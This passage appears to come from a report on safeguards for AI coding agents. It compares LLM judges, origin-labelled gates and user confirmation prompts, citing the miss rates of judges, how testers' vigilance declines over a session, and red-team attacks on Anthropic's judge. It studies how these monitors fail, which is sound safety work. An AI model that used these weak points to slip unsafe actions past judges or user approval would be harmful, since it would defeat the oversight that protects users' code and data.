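Zhang and colleagues found even higher miss rates. GPT-5.4 as a judge allowed 99% of the unsafe actions in their tests, and four improved versions allowed between 79% and 91%. The version that missed the fewest also blocked 29% of harmless actions. The comparison with their gate partly reflects a difference in information, because the gate received labels for the origin of each piece of text, while the judge had to infer the origin from the text.

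### Asking the user instead

The alternative to a judge is to have the user confirm each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused an agent's commands during a coding session. At one point, the software displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

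The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, Anthropic's users approve 97% of these prompts in ordinary use. A confirmation button therefore provides less protection than the logged approvals suggest, especially if it appears often. Users were more selective about larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve.

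Better records can help both a judge and a fixed check. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked Anthropic's judge with synthetic examples of harmful actions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a folder contains unsaved work. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A fixed program could look up whether a repository is public and refuse every upload to a public one. That would prevent some leaks but also block people from publishing open-source code, so the judge still has to decide whether the code being uploaded was meant to be public.
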